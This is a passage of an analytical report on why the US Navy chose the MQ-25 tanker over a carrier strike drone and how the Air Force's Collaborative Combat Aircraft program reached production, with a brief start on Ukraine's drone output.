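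The Navy itself was divided. By Grant's account, supporters of a simpler surveillance drone included Adm. James Winnefeld, a former fighter pilot who chaired the council, along with the Navy's acquisition chief and the aviation and intelligence branches of its staff. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus and the chief of naval operations, Adm. Jonathan Greenert, favored a stealthy strike drone, as did Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, Senator John McCain and Representative Randy Forbes. In other disputes, members of Congress who defended old aircraft usually asked for proof that a replacement worked, but here McCain and Forbes asked for a more ambitious drone than the Pentagon wanted to buy.

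In August 2013 the Navy paid four companies $15 million each for preliminary designs. A month later GAO objected that the Navy planned to field the drone before holding the review that fixes a program's cost and schedule. Congress responded by limiting how many the Navy could acquire before that review. The Navy repeatedly postponed its request for final bids, from summer 2014 to early 2016, and never issued it.

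In March 2015 McCain wrote to the defense secretary that the drone should carry about 4,000 pounds of weapons and fly several times farther than crewed carrier jets. Two months later GAO reported that the first aircraft would not reach the fleet before fiscal year 2022, about two years late. It also warned that adding the strike mission back could require repeating the whole preliminary design. Congress then doubled the program's 2016 budget to push the Navy toward a strike drone, but the Navy did not change its plans.

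The argument delayed the drone without requiring either side to oppose drones. Each side had a reasonable case for the aircraft it wanted, and the Navy built neither while they argued.

### The decision to build a tanker

In February 2016 the Navy replaced UCLASS with an uncrewed tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. The choice surprised congressional staff who followed the program. The Navy had planned to spend more than $3 billion on UCLASS through fiscal year 2022 and expected the tanker to cost more than $2 billion through 2021. A Navy spokesman called this a saving of $1 billion, although the UCLASS figure covered an extra year.

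Adm. John Richardson, who had succeeded Greenert, said he wanted to get an uncrewed aircraft with a legitimate mission onto carriers so that the Navy could learn to use one and add new technology later. A Pentagon expert on the Navy told Aerospace America anonymously that budget officials would otherwise have stopped funding carrier drones until the Navy had its "stuff together." The expert thought the Navy might add stealth and strike capabilities about five years after test flights began.

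Northrop Grumman withdrew from the competition in 2017, apparently because it could not adapt the X-47B efficiently into a tanker. In 2018 the Navy awarded Boeing a fixed-price contract to develop the aircraft, choosing it over General Atomics and Lockheed Martin. Northrop Grumman, which had the most experience landing drones on carriers, therefore had no part in building the Navy's first operational carrier drone.

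### The MQ-25 since 2018

The Boeing-owned T1 demonstrator flew in 2019 and refueled another aircraft in 2021. But it lacked features of the aircraft the Navy had ordered, and those aircraft fell far behind schedule.

| Step | Original plan | What happened, or current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of a developmental aircraft | 2021 | April 2026 |
| Approval to start production | Fiscal year 2023 | May 2026 |
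| First usable capability in the fleet | 2025 | 2029 |

*Sources: Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) and DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office.*

The MQ-25A first flew on April 25, 2026, for about two hours, according to the U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). Navy and Boeing pilots directed it from a ground station. On its second flight, the aircraft managed its own engine, guidance and controls as it followed a mission plan. Boeing announced the second flight in July, according to Satam's *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (2026).

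The Navy had approved production in May, between the two flights, when it had flown the real design only once. DOT&E had warned that there was not enough data for the decision. Most of the earlier flight data came from T1, which had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and was flown by Boeing from its own ground station. DOT&E had not observed those flights and has yet to approve any plan for testing the MQ-25 under operational conditions.

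This haste is evidence that the Navy is not stalling the tanker. Most of the delay seems to have come from production problems. Program officials told GAO about trouble with wiring tests, vibration monitoring and the approval of parts for the first test aircraft. A machinists' strike at Boeing between August and November 2025 will delay the test aircraft by an estimated seven months. Seven components have become obsolete before the fleet has received any aircraft, and the program has replaced or resolved only two of them. The Navy's only carrier tankers are fighters it would rather use for other missions, so nobody was protecting a crewed tanker.

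Congress has not slowed the tanker program either. It provided $1.03 billion for 2026, $10 million less than the Navy requested, and added $100 million in separate legislation to speed up production. The House and Senate bills for 2027 would provide the full $1.75 billion requested.

The Navy awarded the first production contract for the MQ-25 on September 14, 2026. The $562 million pays for three aircraft and, for three more, the parts that take a long time to make (*Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, Seapower, 2026). Deliveries should begin in 2029. Boeing now has 14 aircraft under contract, 11 of them for testing (D'Urso, *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*, 2026). The Navy plans to have 76 in all, including 67 for operations.

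The tanker has also become expensive. In 2018, informal estimates put it at about $100 million per aircraft. By April 2026, the Pentagon expected the program to cost $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million per aircraft. The true increase is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the earlier one may have left out development and prices have risen since. Still, each aircraft will cost far more than one would expect of an "affordable first step".

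In October 2026 the crew of the USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, controlled an MQ-25 by satellite while the aircraft was at Boeing's plant in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away (Seapower, *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station*, 2026). Boeing moved a second airframe to final assembly the same month (Satam, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*, 2026). Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* described carrier tests of precision landing and of flying in the ship's airspace as still ahead.

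In November, Boeing and the Navy were preparing the MQ-25 for its first trip to a carrier, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* (2026). The older T1 demonstrator has already been aboard one. D'Urso's *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* (2026) identifies it in Navy photographs from an exercise in the Atlantic.

### The crewed fighter bought in the same month

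On September 29, 2026, fifteen days after the tanker contract, the Navy gave Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion for the F/A-XX, a crewed stealth fighter for its carriers. The F/A-XX will begin to replace the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, the Navy's main carrier fighter, in the 2030s. F/A-XX pilots will also be able to control semi-autonomous drones, according to *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter* (Losey, 2026).

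The fighter contract is about 36 times the size of the tanker contract, but that ratio exaggerates the Navy's preference for the fighter, because the $562 million tanker contract buys one small batch from an eight-year-old program. The tanker's whole estimated cost is a fairer comparison. Developing and buying 76 tankers would cost an estimated $19.4 billion, slightly less than this one fighter contract.

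In April 2025 Rear Adm. Michael Donnelly, then head of the Navy's air warfare division, said that F/A-XX "could be our last tactical manned fighter." But if the Navy keeps F/A-XX as long as it has kept earlier fighters, crewed jets will fly from carriers for decades.

### Whether aviators protected their jets

One argument is that aviators protected crewed strike aircraft because an armed drone would have taken deck space from fighters and money from the F-35 and a planned successor to the Super Hornet. POGO argues that removing the drone's weapons ended that threat and also gave the existing jets longer reach. Grant also concludes that the drone competed directly with plans for crewed fighters, citing among other sources a 2014 article from USNI News, a naval news service, headlined "UCLASS Requirements Shifted to Preserve Navy's Next Generation Fighter."

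The naval officers Grant interviewed disagreed about whether naval aviators opposed carrier drones. Capt. Edward McCabe, who flew patrol aircraft, said that naval aviators had fought the X-47 and UCLASS until they went away. Capt. Markus Gudmundsson thought pride was involved. The Navy grades every carrier landing and pilots build their reputations on the grades, so a machine that lands itself threatens something they value. Capt. Michael Wallace, who had commanded a carrier air wing, said fighter pilots were not hostile. He thought they found the technology exciting but that nobody had explained what they would use it for. As evidence, he said carrier pilots had welcomed live video from Air Force drones in their cockpits over Iraq and Afghanistan.

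Wallace's example concerns a drone that helps a fighter pilot, so it is weak evidence of how pilots would receive one that replaced them. McCabe's statement is more direct, but he came from outside the fighter community. All of them were recalling events from several years before.

The positions people took in the UCLASS dispute fit the argument fairly well. The Navy's aviation branch wanted the less capable drone, and Greenert, a submariner with no fighter career to defend, wanted the more capable one. But Richardson, who defended the tanker, was also a submariner. If loyalty to fighters drove the decision, it must have done so through the staff who prepared the options or through the budget, because Richardson, the top admiral, did not share it.

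A strike drone bought in quantity would have threatened crewed jets much more than the X-47B did. In 1996 the Navy planned to spend $81 billion on 1,000 Super Hornets. It spent $1.4 billion on the X-47, less than 2 percent of that amount. Aviators could therefore tolerate a successful demonstration for years. The conflict would have become serious only when the Navy had to choose what to buy in quantity, and at that point it changed the drone's mission.

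### The Navy's case on budget, stealth and autonomy

The unnamed Pentagon expert gave Aerospace America a different explanation. He said that stealth was extremely expensive and that strike missions would need large advances in autonomous flight and machine learning, so the Navy could not deliver everything it wanted with the money and time available. He also denied that the X-47B was nearly a finished weapon. Its flight systems were at least ten years old, and Northrop Grumman had designed it as a test bed, which made it inefficient for any particular mission.

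Connor, who admired the X-47B, broadly agrees with him about the technology. Finding and hitting mobile or camouflaged targets would have required substantial progress in sensors and artificial intelligence. People could not reliably choose the targets remotely, because an enemy with strong air defenses would probably try to jam the radio link. A less autonomous drone could have attacked buildings and other fixed targets using stored coordinates. It would have added less, because the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles already do that, although the drone would have been reusable.

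The MQ-25's troubles support the Navy's caution. Boeing needed almost eight years to fly a tanker with no stealth or weapons, so a stealthy strike drone would probably have taken longer and cost more. But the tanker has not come as quickly as promised either. In 2016 the Navy expected to field it in 2023 or 2024, and the current estimate is 2029.

Adm. Gary Roughead, a former chief of naval operations, argued that because a new aircraft takes eight to ten years to develop, starting with a tanker would delay a strike drone by that long. Roughead had joined the board of Northrop Grumman, which stood to gain from a strike drone, but the delay has been longer than he predicted.

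The budget argument is harder to assess because affordability depends on what else a service wants to buy. In 2015 Connor judged that a crewed fighter with the stealth and range planned for UCLASS was even further beyond the Navy's budget than the drone. Eleven years later the Navy has signed a contract for a crewed stealth fighter and still has no strike drone, which suggests it found money for stealth when the aircraft carried a pilot. However, legal limits on defense spending were tight when the Navy dropped UCLASS, whereas the 2027 defense request is the largest in the country's history. It is impossible to know whether the Navy would have bought a stealthy drone in 2016 with a 2026 budget.

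### How the tanker serves the existing fleet

Critics of the tanker objected mainly to its range. China's DF-21D missile can hit a ship about 1,150 miles away. To stay out of the missile's reach, a carrier needs aircraft that can fly farther than that and return.

| Aircraft or weapon | Reach, in miles |
|---|---|
| Super Hornet without refueling | 580 |
| F-35C, crewed stealth fighter, without refueling | 690 |
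| Super Hornet with a tanker | 700 to 870 |
| DF-21D missile | 1,150 |
| X-47B without refueling | about 1,200 |
| Strike drone proposed by Jerry Hendrix | more than 1,700 |

*Sources: Aerospace America and, for the Super Hornet with a tanker, POGO. The X-47B's figure is half its total range, to allow for the return trip. The 870 miles applies POGO's estimate of a 50 percent gain to the 580 miles in the first row.*

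By these figures, a Super Hornet refueled by a tanker still falls almost 300 miles short, so a carrier would have to sail within range of the missile to attack targets near its launchers. Hendrix, a retired Navy captain then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, wanted a drone that could strike from outside that range. The X-47B would barely have managed it, and adding weapons would probably have reduced its range.

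The Navy wanted the tanker because about one in four of its carrier-based F/A-18s was refueling the others, which wore out the tanking jets early and took them away from combat. The MQ-25 should deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel about 575 miles from the ship, roughly as much as a Super Hornet can (Congressional Research Service). Officials can therefore estimate fairly easily how many drones would replace one tanking fighter, which they could not do for a strike drone.

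The number of drones needed for refueling matters because deck space is limited. Suppose a carrier has 40 Super Hornets and uses ten as tankers, leaving 30 to fight. If each drone took the space of one fighter and five drones could do the refueling, the ship would have 35 Super Hornets free to fight. If it needed ten drones, it would still have only 30. Since an MQ-25 will carry about as much fuel per trip as a Super Hornet, the gain depends on its staying up longer or flying more often.

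Even with no gain in numbers, the MQ-25 would let the Navy put fewer hours on its Super Hornets. The Navy says the drone will preserve their service life, according to Seapower. Extending an old platform's life also delays the point at which replacing it saves money, so the MQ-25 could delay an uncrewed strike aircraft even as it becomes the Navy's first operational carrier drone.

The Navy's choice of a tanker over a strike drone is the best evidence for lock-in as an explanation. The Navy already had the carriers, the jets, and the spare parts and mechanics aboard each ship, and a tanker made all of them more useful. Grant's interviewees stressed how little room a carrier has for a new aircraft's parts and maintenance crews. A strike drone would have needed that room too, and would have had to be valuable enough to justify removing another aircraft. An analyst with no stake in fighters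 could have recommended the tanker for these reasons.

Lock-in may also begin to help drones. The Navy is installing control stations and networks on its carriers for the MQ-25, and it intends to use the same system to control later uncrewed aircraft. In 2026, the USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first carrier fully ready for the MQ-25. The most concrete benefit of starting with a tanker is that the Navy will not have to pay for this equipment again for its next carrier drone.

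### What the evidence cannot settle

The sunk-cost error explains the least. The Navy gave up a demonstrator it had spent $1.4 billion on, and the tanker's defenders did not justify it by pointing to money already spent on fighters. The tanker's critics were the ones who appealed to past work. Keven Gambold, a consultant who had commanded a Predator squadron, compared the change to having a Formula 1 car that was almost ready and deciding to "buy a scooter."

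Technical immaturity and lock-in explain much of why the Navy built a tanker first, but neither fully explains why it did not also keep developing a strike drone at a modest cost, as it had with the X-47B. Organizational interest may explain this, but so may a budget office that refused to pay for two carrier drones at once. The X-47B passed its tests, but they did not cover combat, and the Navy moved the money that would have gone to its successor into another drone. It is therefore not a clear case of a working drone that lost its funding to a crewed aircraft.

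Much of the evidence that might show which explanation is right is also unavailable. The draft request for UCLASS bids is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials chose its requirements to save money or to protect the next fighter. No other navy had tried to fly a stealthy strike drone from a carrier at the time. Turkey has since flown drones from a warship that carries no crewed jets, but it faces different missions.

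In 2016 the Navy said that autonomy was immature and money was short, and that a strike drone could follow once the service had learned to operate a tanker. By the early 2030s it should have MQ-25s on several carriers, along with control stations that can direct other drones. If it still declines to buy an uncrewed aircraft that can strike without a fighter nearby, immature technology will be a much less plausible explanation.

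## Loyal wingmen

In April 2024, the US Air Force picked two companies to build its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and it ordered the aircraft into production in June 2026. The Navy took almost eight years to reach the same point with its tanker drone. CCAs are uncrewed jets that carry air-to-air missiles, so their job is much closer to a fighter pilot's than a tanker's is, and pilots lead the Air Force.

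One explanation is that the Air Force accepted these drones quickly because they assist its fighters instead of replacing them. Another is that the software cannot yet fight alone, so pairing it with a pilot is the best way to use it. Both could be true, but they lead to different expectations about the next ten years.

### What the pilot commands

A pilot cannot fly a fighter and steer two other aircraft at the same time, and an enemy would try to jam the radio links that remote steering needs. The pilot therefore gives a loyal wingman a task, and the drone's software works out how to do it.

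An F-35 pilot who expects enemy fighters ahead could send one drone forward to search with its radar and keep an armed drone off to the side. Software on each drone would choose its route, speed and altitude, keep it clear of other aircraft and point its sensors. If the forward drone found a target, the pilot would decide whether to have the armed drone launch a missile at it.

Switching on a radar gives away an aircraft's position, so a drone can scout with its radar on while the fighter keeps its own off. Drones also add weapons. An F-35 can carry four AIM-120s, the main American long-range air-to-air missile, inside its body without spoiling its stealth. Two drones with two missiles each would double that.

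*US Air Force readies to award collaborative combat aircraft deals* (Losey, 2024) reported that Frank Kendall, who launched the program as Air Force secretary, wanted several types of drone for strikes, surveillance, jamming and drawing enemy fire. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), people will stay involved in operating them, but later versions may respond to changes in a battle faster than a human operator could. A software update could therefore shift the division of work between pilot and drone without any change to the aircraft.

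### Buying the software separately

A loyal wingman needs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy handles takeoff, landing and basic maneuvers. The manufacturer normally writes it because it depends closely on how a particular airframe behaves. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out the pilot's instructions, for example by choosing where to search or how to get into position for a shot. With some care, programmers can write it to run on many airframes.

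The Air Force buys mission autonomy software and aircraft under separate contracts. It also owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard that defines how mission software exchanges information with the rest of the aircraft. Any mission software that follows the standard should run on any drone that follows it.

In June 2026 the Air Force chose six companies for a six-year pool of mission software suppliers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them (Anduril, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) also won money to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six companies throughout the six years. It will pay a company's full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

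The first benefit of the separation is speed. Andrew Hunter, who ran Air Force acquisition under Kendall, told reporters in 2024 that the autonomous software was the hardest part of the program and that the first version would be fairly limited. A single contract for aircraft and software could have left finished aircraft sitting idle until the software was ready. The F-35 had this problem for a year from July 2023, when the Pentagon refused to accept new jets because the software for an upgraded computer was not ready. Buying CCA's software separately is also close to what GAO recommends for immature technology.

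A-GRA could also weaken lock-in. When one company controls an aircraft's software, the service has to go back to that company for every change, and replacing the aircraft means starting again with new software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes preventing this "vendor lock" as the purpose of A-GRA. If it works, the service can put new software on old drones and buy new drones with software that pilots already know. The Army kept pairing its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones long after the Shadow was out of date, and a common standard would make that kind of mistake easier to undo.

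The separation is incomplete, however. Anduril and General Atomics, which build the airframes, are both in the software pool. Once the Air Force picks a main supplier, pilots will train on that company's product and have a reason to stay with it. The public evidence that software can move between aircraft is also thin. Defense Daily's *Air Force CCA Mission Autonomy Phase Begins* reported semi-autonomous test flights with software from Collins and Shield AI, but each company was working with a different aircraft. Those flights show that both drones accept outside software, but not that the same software can run on either one.

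### Valkyrie, Skyborg and Ghost Bat

The Air Force had been trying out loyal wingmen for years before CCA. In 2016 its research laboratory hired Kratos, a maker of target drones, to design a jet that commanders could accept losing. The result, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, first flew in March 2019. Rockets launch it from a rail and it lands by parachute, so it does not need a runway. The laboratory wanted each one to cost $2 million to $3 million.

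Skyborg, another project of the same laboratory, aimed to develop an "autonomy core," software that could fly several kinds of drone. In April 2021 the core flew a small Kratos drone for about two hours, and in June it flew a much larger General Atomics jet. These flights showed that one program could fly different companies' aircraft, five years before the Air Force ordered CCAs on that principle. In July 2023 the laboratory flew a Valkyrie for three hours using software trained by machine learning.

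But the Air Force did not order the Valkyrie in quantity, and Kratos was not among the five companies that won CCA design contracts. The airframe was promising but lacked the software and weapons it needed to help a fighter win an air battle. It flew two years before Skyborg's software did, and its designers had sized its weapons bay for small bombs rather than long-range air-to-air missiles. These gaps help explain why a pilot-led service passed over a cheap, working drone for seven years.

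The Marine Corps did want the Valkyrie. According to IDGA, a conference organizer, Northrop Grumman won a 24-month agreement to fit its software and mission equipment to the Valkyrie as the Marines' first CCA. The Marines had already flown the aircraft to learn what they needed from it. They plan to fight from small, scattered bases, where a drone that needs no runway is especially useful. These needs probably explain the two services' different choices better than their attitudes toward drones do.

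Australia started at about the same time as the Air Force. Boeing's Australian branch unveiled the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in 2019 and first flew it in February 2021. It is about 38 feet long, and crews can swap its nose to change the sensors. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat, working with a crewed fighter and a crewed radar plane, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. Australia ordered six operational Ghost Bats that month.

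Australia has only about a tenth as many fighters as the US Air Force, so it had less to protect. It still took nearly five years to get from the drone's first flight to an order for operational aircraft, and it too designed the drone as a partner for crewed aircraft. This is mild evidence against the idea that a large fighter fleet is the main cause of delay, since Australia also has much less money to spend on development and pilots lead its air force too.

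### From five companies to production

In 2023 an Air Force official described a possible fleet of 1,000 CCAs. The following year the Air Force gave design contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and in April it kept Anduril and General Atomics to build the first batch, called Increment 1. The three companies it dropped have long histories of building crewed combat aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on August 27, 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October.

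The production contracts followed on June 17, 2026, four months ahead of schedule according to the Air Force. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* estimates their value at $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft. That estimate is based on Kendall's original price target, so it does not show that the companies have met it.

The Air Force placed these orders before either drone had fired a missile. In July a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, the program's first live shot, according to *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The target was virtual, and Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the missile had locked on to it and tracked it. In November the YFQ-42A became the first CCA to fire a missile from inside its body, also at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis,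 2026). The tests show that the drones can release a missile safely and give it a target to follow. They are much weaker evidence that the drones can find an enemy that is hiding or jamming, and neither missile was fired at a real aircraft, unlike the Ghost Bat's.

In September, between those two shots, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service planned to field at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Three months earlier, he had spoken of buying more than 150 by the end of the decade. The eventual goal remains about 1,000.

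### Prices and numbers

Kendall hoped a CCA would cost about $30 million, a third as much as an F-35. By March 2026 the official in charge of the Air Force's fighter programs said the CCA was beating that goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

The most expensive aircraft that CCAs will accompany is the F-47, a crewed stealth fighter meant to replace the F-22. The Air Force had paused the program to rethink its requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Fighter* (2025), but in March 2025 President Trump announced that it would go ahead with Boeing as the builder. Janes reported plans for a first flight in 2028 and a fleet of at least 185, the number of F-22s the Air Force has today. Air Data News reports projections of around $300 million per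 aircraft.

The Air Force also plans to increase its number of crewed fighters. It had 1,098 in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), and in 2025 it set a goal of 1,558 by 2035. In October 2026, Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*, reported a slightly lower goal of 1,509, with F-35s making up 40 percent. The planned growth is smaller than it looks, because the goal includes spare aircraft that the older counting method behind the 1,098 figure leaves out. The Air Force says these spares are about 15 percent of the aircraft in combat units, so the comparable figure for today is probably near 1,300.

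| Aircraft | Price each | Planned number |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, Increment 1 | $30 million or less (target) | At least 500 CCAs of all types by 2032, about 1,000 eventually |
| F-35A | About $90 million by Kendall's comparison, $129 million in the 2027 request | About 600 by 2035 |
| F-47 | About $300 million (projection) | At least 185 |

*Sources: Air & Space Forces Magazine, DefenseScoop, Congressional Research Service, Scanlon, Janes, Air Data News. The $129 million is the $3.1 billion requested for 24 aircraft in the regular budget, divided by 24, and may include more than the aircraft alone.*

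One F-47 would therefore cost as much as ten CCAs, and 185 F-47s would cost about $55 billion, compared with $30 billion for 1,000 drones. The drones may also be cheap to keep, because pilots could do most of their CCA training in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance. But an F-47 or F-35 can do things that no number of Increment 1 drones can, including commanding the drones.

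If the plans hold, the Air Force will have about one CCA for every three crewed fighters in the early 2030s. That is far below the ratio of two drones per fighter, which was meant only for the 500 or so most advanced jets.

### How CCA avoided the usual delays

CCA built on earlier work. In 2023 Anduril bought Blue Force Technologies, which had already developed the drone that became the YFQ-44A. General Atomics based its entry on the XQ-67A, an experimental aircraft, and the Air Force had already spent years working on autonomous software. The 26 months between the choice of companies and the production order therefore understate the total development time, as the LUCAS attack drone's timeline did. Major programs take an average of 12 years to deliver a usable capability. A full comparison isn't possible yet, but the Air Force expects CCA to reach that point near the end of the decade, which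 would be about half the average time.

CCA got its money without a fight over funding for crewed fighters. In 2024, Senate appropriators recommended giving CCA its own budget line, separate from the new crewed fighter. In 2026, CCA got $677 million in one-time money and only $151 million from the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase*. The Air Force therefore didn't have to cut anything else to provide more than four-fifths of CCA's funding that year. The law that provided the one-time money also gave extra money to the F-47.

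The Air Force also brought in users early. Its Nevada-based Experimental Operations Unit works out how squadrons will use the drones while engineers are still testing them, whereas most programs leave such questions until an aircraft is nearly finished. In April 2026, two months before the production order, the unit flew several missions at Edwards Air Force Base to practice keeping a CCA running in wartime conditions, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*.

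GAO's 2026 weapons assessment reviews 12 Air Force programs individually, but not CCA. Most of what the public knows about CCA's speed and price therefore comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers, who have an incentive to present it as a success.

### Why the drones fly with fighters

Much of the evidence fits the view that a pilot-led service accepted these drones because they did not threaten its fighters. The Air Force arrived at 1,000 CCAs by counting fighters and multiplying by two. A planner who started from the needs of a war might have counted targets or missions instead. Hunter said the program consulted closely with Air Combat Command, the headquarters that fighter pilots have traditionally led. The service's 2025 plan says CCAs will "augment" crewed fighters, not replace them.

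The Air Force's history also offers some support. It neglected Robert Gates's instruction to let one person on the ground control several drones, but has since embraced the idea with a fighter pilot in charge. The technology improved a great deal in between, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

Pairing also affects the drone's design. A drone that accompanies an F-35 has to reach the same area at the same time with a useful missile. These demands probably explain much of the difference between the Valkyrie's target price of $2 million to $3 million and CCA's $30 million. The Air Force could in theory have bought ten Valkyries for the price of one CCA. Whether ten would be more useful depends on the mission, and no public test has compared them. Ten drones that could not carry the right missile would be poor value for air combat, but they might be good value for confusing enemy radars.

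There is also good evidence that the software needs a pilot nearby. Steckler found that current models struggle with judgments that depend on context, such as telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one. Some of his objections apply less to CCAs. He notes that larger drones may carry sensors and computers that small ones cannot, and the sky has fewer objects to confuse than the ground. In September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard.

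Dogfighting is a narrow skill, however. War also requires judging whether a distant radar contact is hostile, whether attacking it is worth revealing a position, and whether the plan still makes sense after half the formation is lost. A nearby pilot can make those judgments and relay them over a short radio link, which is harder to jam than a link to a distant base. For this reason, an analyst with no attachment to fighters could easily recommend teaming them with drones in 2026.

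The two explanations differ more in what they predict for the 2030s. If immature software is the only reason for pairing, then the drones should work more independently as the software improves, and the Air Force should need fewer fighters than it would without them. There are signs of this greater independence. In early 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Air Force thought CCAs could potentially fly alone or in small groups. Meink said in September 2026 that the 500 drones would be "performing many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today."

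There is little sign of the second change. Between June and September 2026, the Air Force raised its plans from more than 150 CCAs by 2030 to at least 500 by 2032. In October, its goal for crewed fighters was just 49 lower than the year before, a cut of 3 percent. The Air Force may need both the new drones and the new jets, because its fighters average 27 years old and it has fewer than the law requires. But if hundreds of drones are going to fly many of the fighters' missions, a cut of 49 is surprisingly small.

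Congress is also pushing for more crewed fighters. The versions of the 2027 defense policy bill from the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee would both require at least 1,369 combat fighters by the end of 2030, and the House version would require 1,558 by the end of 2035. Like the current minimum, these minimums would not count CCAs, so the Air Force would have to enlarge its crewed fleet if either version became law.

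The current state of the software is probably enough to explain why a pilot supervises the drones today. It explains less well why a plan for 2035 includes so many crewed fighters, since nobody knows what the software will be able to do by then. Organizational interest and the law seem to be more important reasons for that plan. The Air Force is willing to buy drones that fly without fighters, but mostly to replace other drones. It wants 500 new Massed Modular Aircraft by 2032 to replace the Reaper.

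### What could still slow it down

Reaching the goal of 500 will require a much bigger budget. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in 2027, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calculates would pay for around 40 if each cost under $25 million. Buying the other 460 evenly over the following four years, at $30 million each, would mean 115 a year for about $3.5 billion, more than the Air Force requested for F-35s in the 2027 regular budget. Two manufacturers would also have to deliver a combined 60 percent as many aircraft a year as Lockheed Martin, which delivered 191 F-35s to all its customers in 2025. CCA has not yet had to compete with fighters for money, but at this scale it probably would.

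Congress could make that competition harder for the drones. The stopgap law limits production in what was supposed to be the first year of large CCA purchases. The draft policy bills would also authorize multiyear contracts for the F-35 and F-15EX. These contracts usually lower the price in return for a commitment to several years of funding, and they are expensive to break. If budgets tightened, the Air Force would find it easier to delay drones than fighters. In April 2026 the commanders of 22 state National Guards asked Congress to fund such contracts so that squadrons flying old F-16s would receive new crewed jets.

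The Air Force has not decided where to base hundreds of drones. It chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred location for the first unit, which has to be ready to deploy quickly. In a war with China, it would spread aircraft over many small airfields so that missiles could not destroy them all at once, and each airfield would need fuel, spare parts, weapons and mechanics for the drones. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress ask how the Air Force will store and transport so many large aircraft. Increment 1 drones take off from runways, which makes them harder to base than the Valkyrie, which can launch without one.

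Training in simulators saves money, but pilots who rarely fly with a real CCA will have little experience of how it behaves in bad weather or when its software fails, and they may not trust it in combat. Mechanics will also get less practice. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a plan to bring F-35 units and the National Guard into CCA operations, which suggests that much of the fighter force was not yet involved. The Air Force does, however, have a staffing reason to want the drones. It was 1,900 pilots short in 2024, and Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* lists the shortage among the reasons for the program.

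The drones will also need missiles. Giving 500 CCAs two AIM-120s each would take 1,000 missiles for a single mission. At roughly $1 million apiece, the missiles would cost about as much as the Air Force wants to spend on the drones in 2027. Crewed fighters use the same missile, so in a long war CCAs might be grounded for lack of missiles.

Manufacturers are less of an obstacle than they might have been, because a company that can sell both crewed fighters and drones has less reason to lobby against either. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, lost the competition for Increment 1 but is using its own money to build five stealthy Vectis drones. It plans the first flight for 2027 (D'Urso, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Expands Vectis Production With Four Additional Aircraft*). The Air Force planned to involve more than 20 companies in Increment 2, the next batch.

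Fighter purchases may fall behind schedule as well. The Air Force's 2025 plan called for buying about 100 F-35s a year by 2030, but its budget projections show only 48. Aviation Week's *USAF Outlines New Fighter Goals, May Eye Bombers, CCAs For Help* calls the fighter goal an uphill climb. Drones might then take over some missions because the Air Force has too few fighters to fly them, even if it never decides to replace crewed jets with drones.

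## Ukraine, Turkey and China: does less legacy investment mean faster adoption?

If the US Air Force runs short of fighters, it may give some of their missions to drones. Ukraine and Turkey have already faced a similar shortage. Ukraine met the Russian invasion of 2022 with an aging Soviet-built air force and almost no navy, and Turkey lost access to the F-35 in 2019. If investment in crewed platforms slows the adoption of drones, both countries should have adopted them faster than the United States. China should have adopted them slowly, because it is buying crewed fighters and aircraft carriers in quantity.

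### Ukraine before and after the invasion

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

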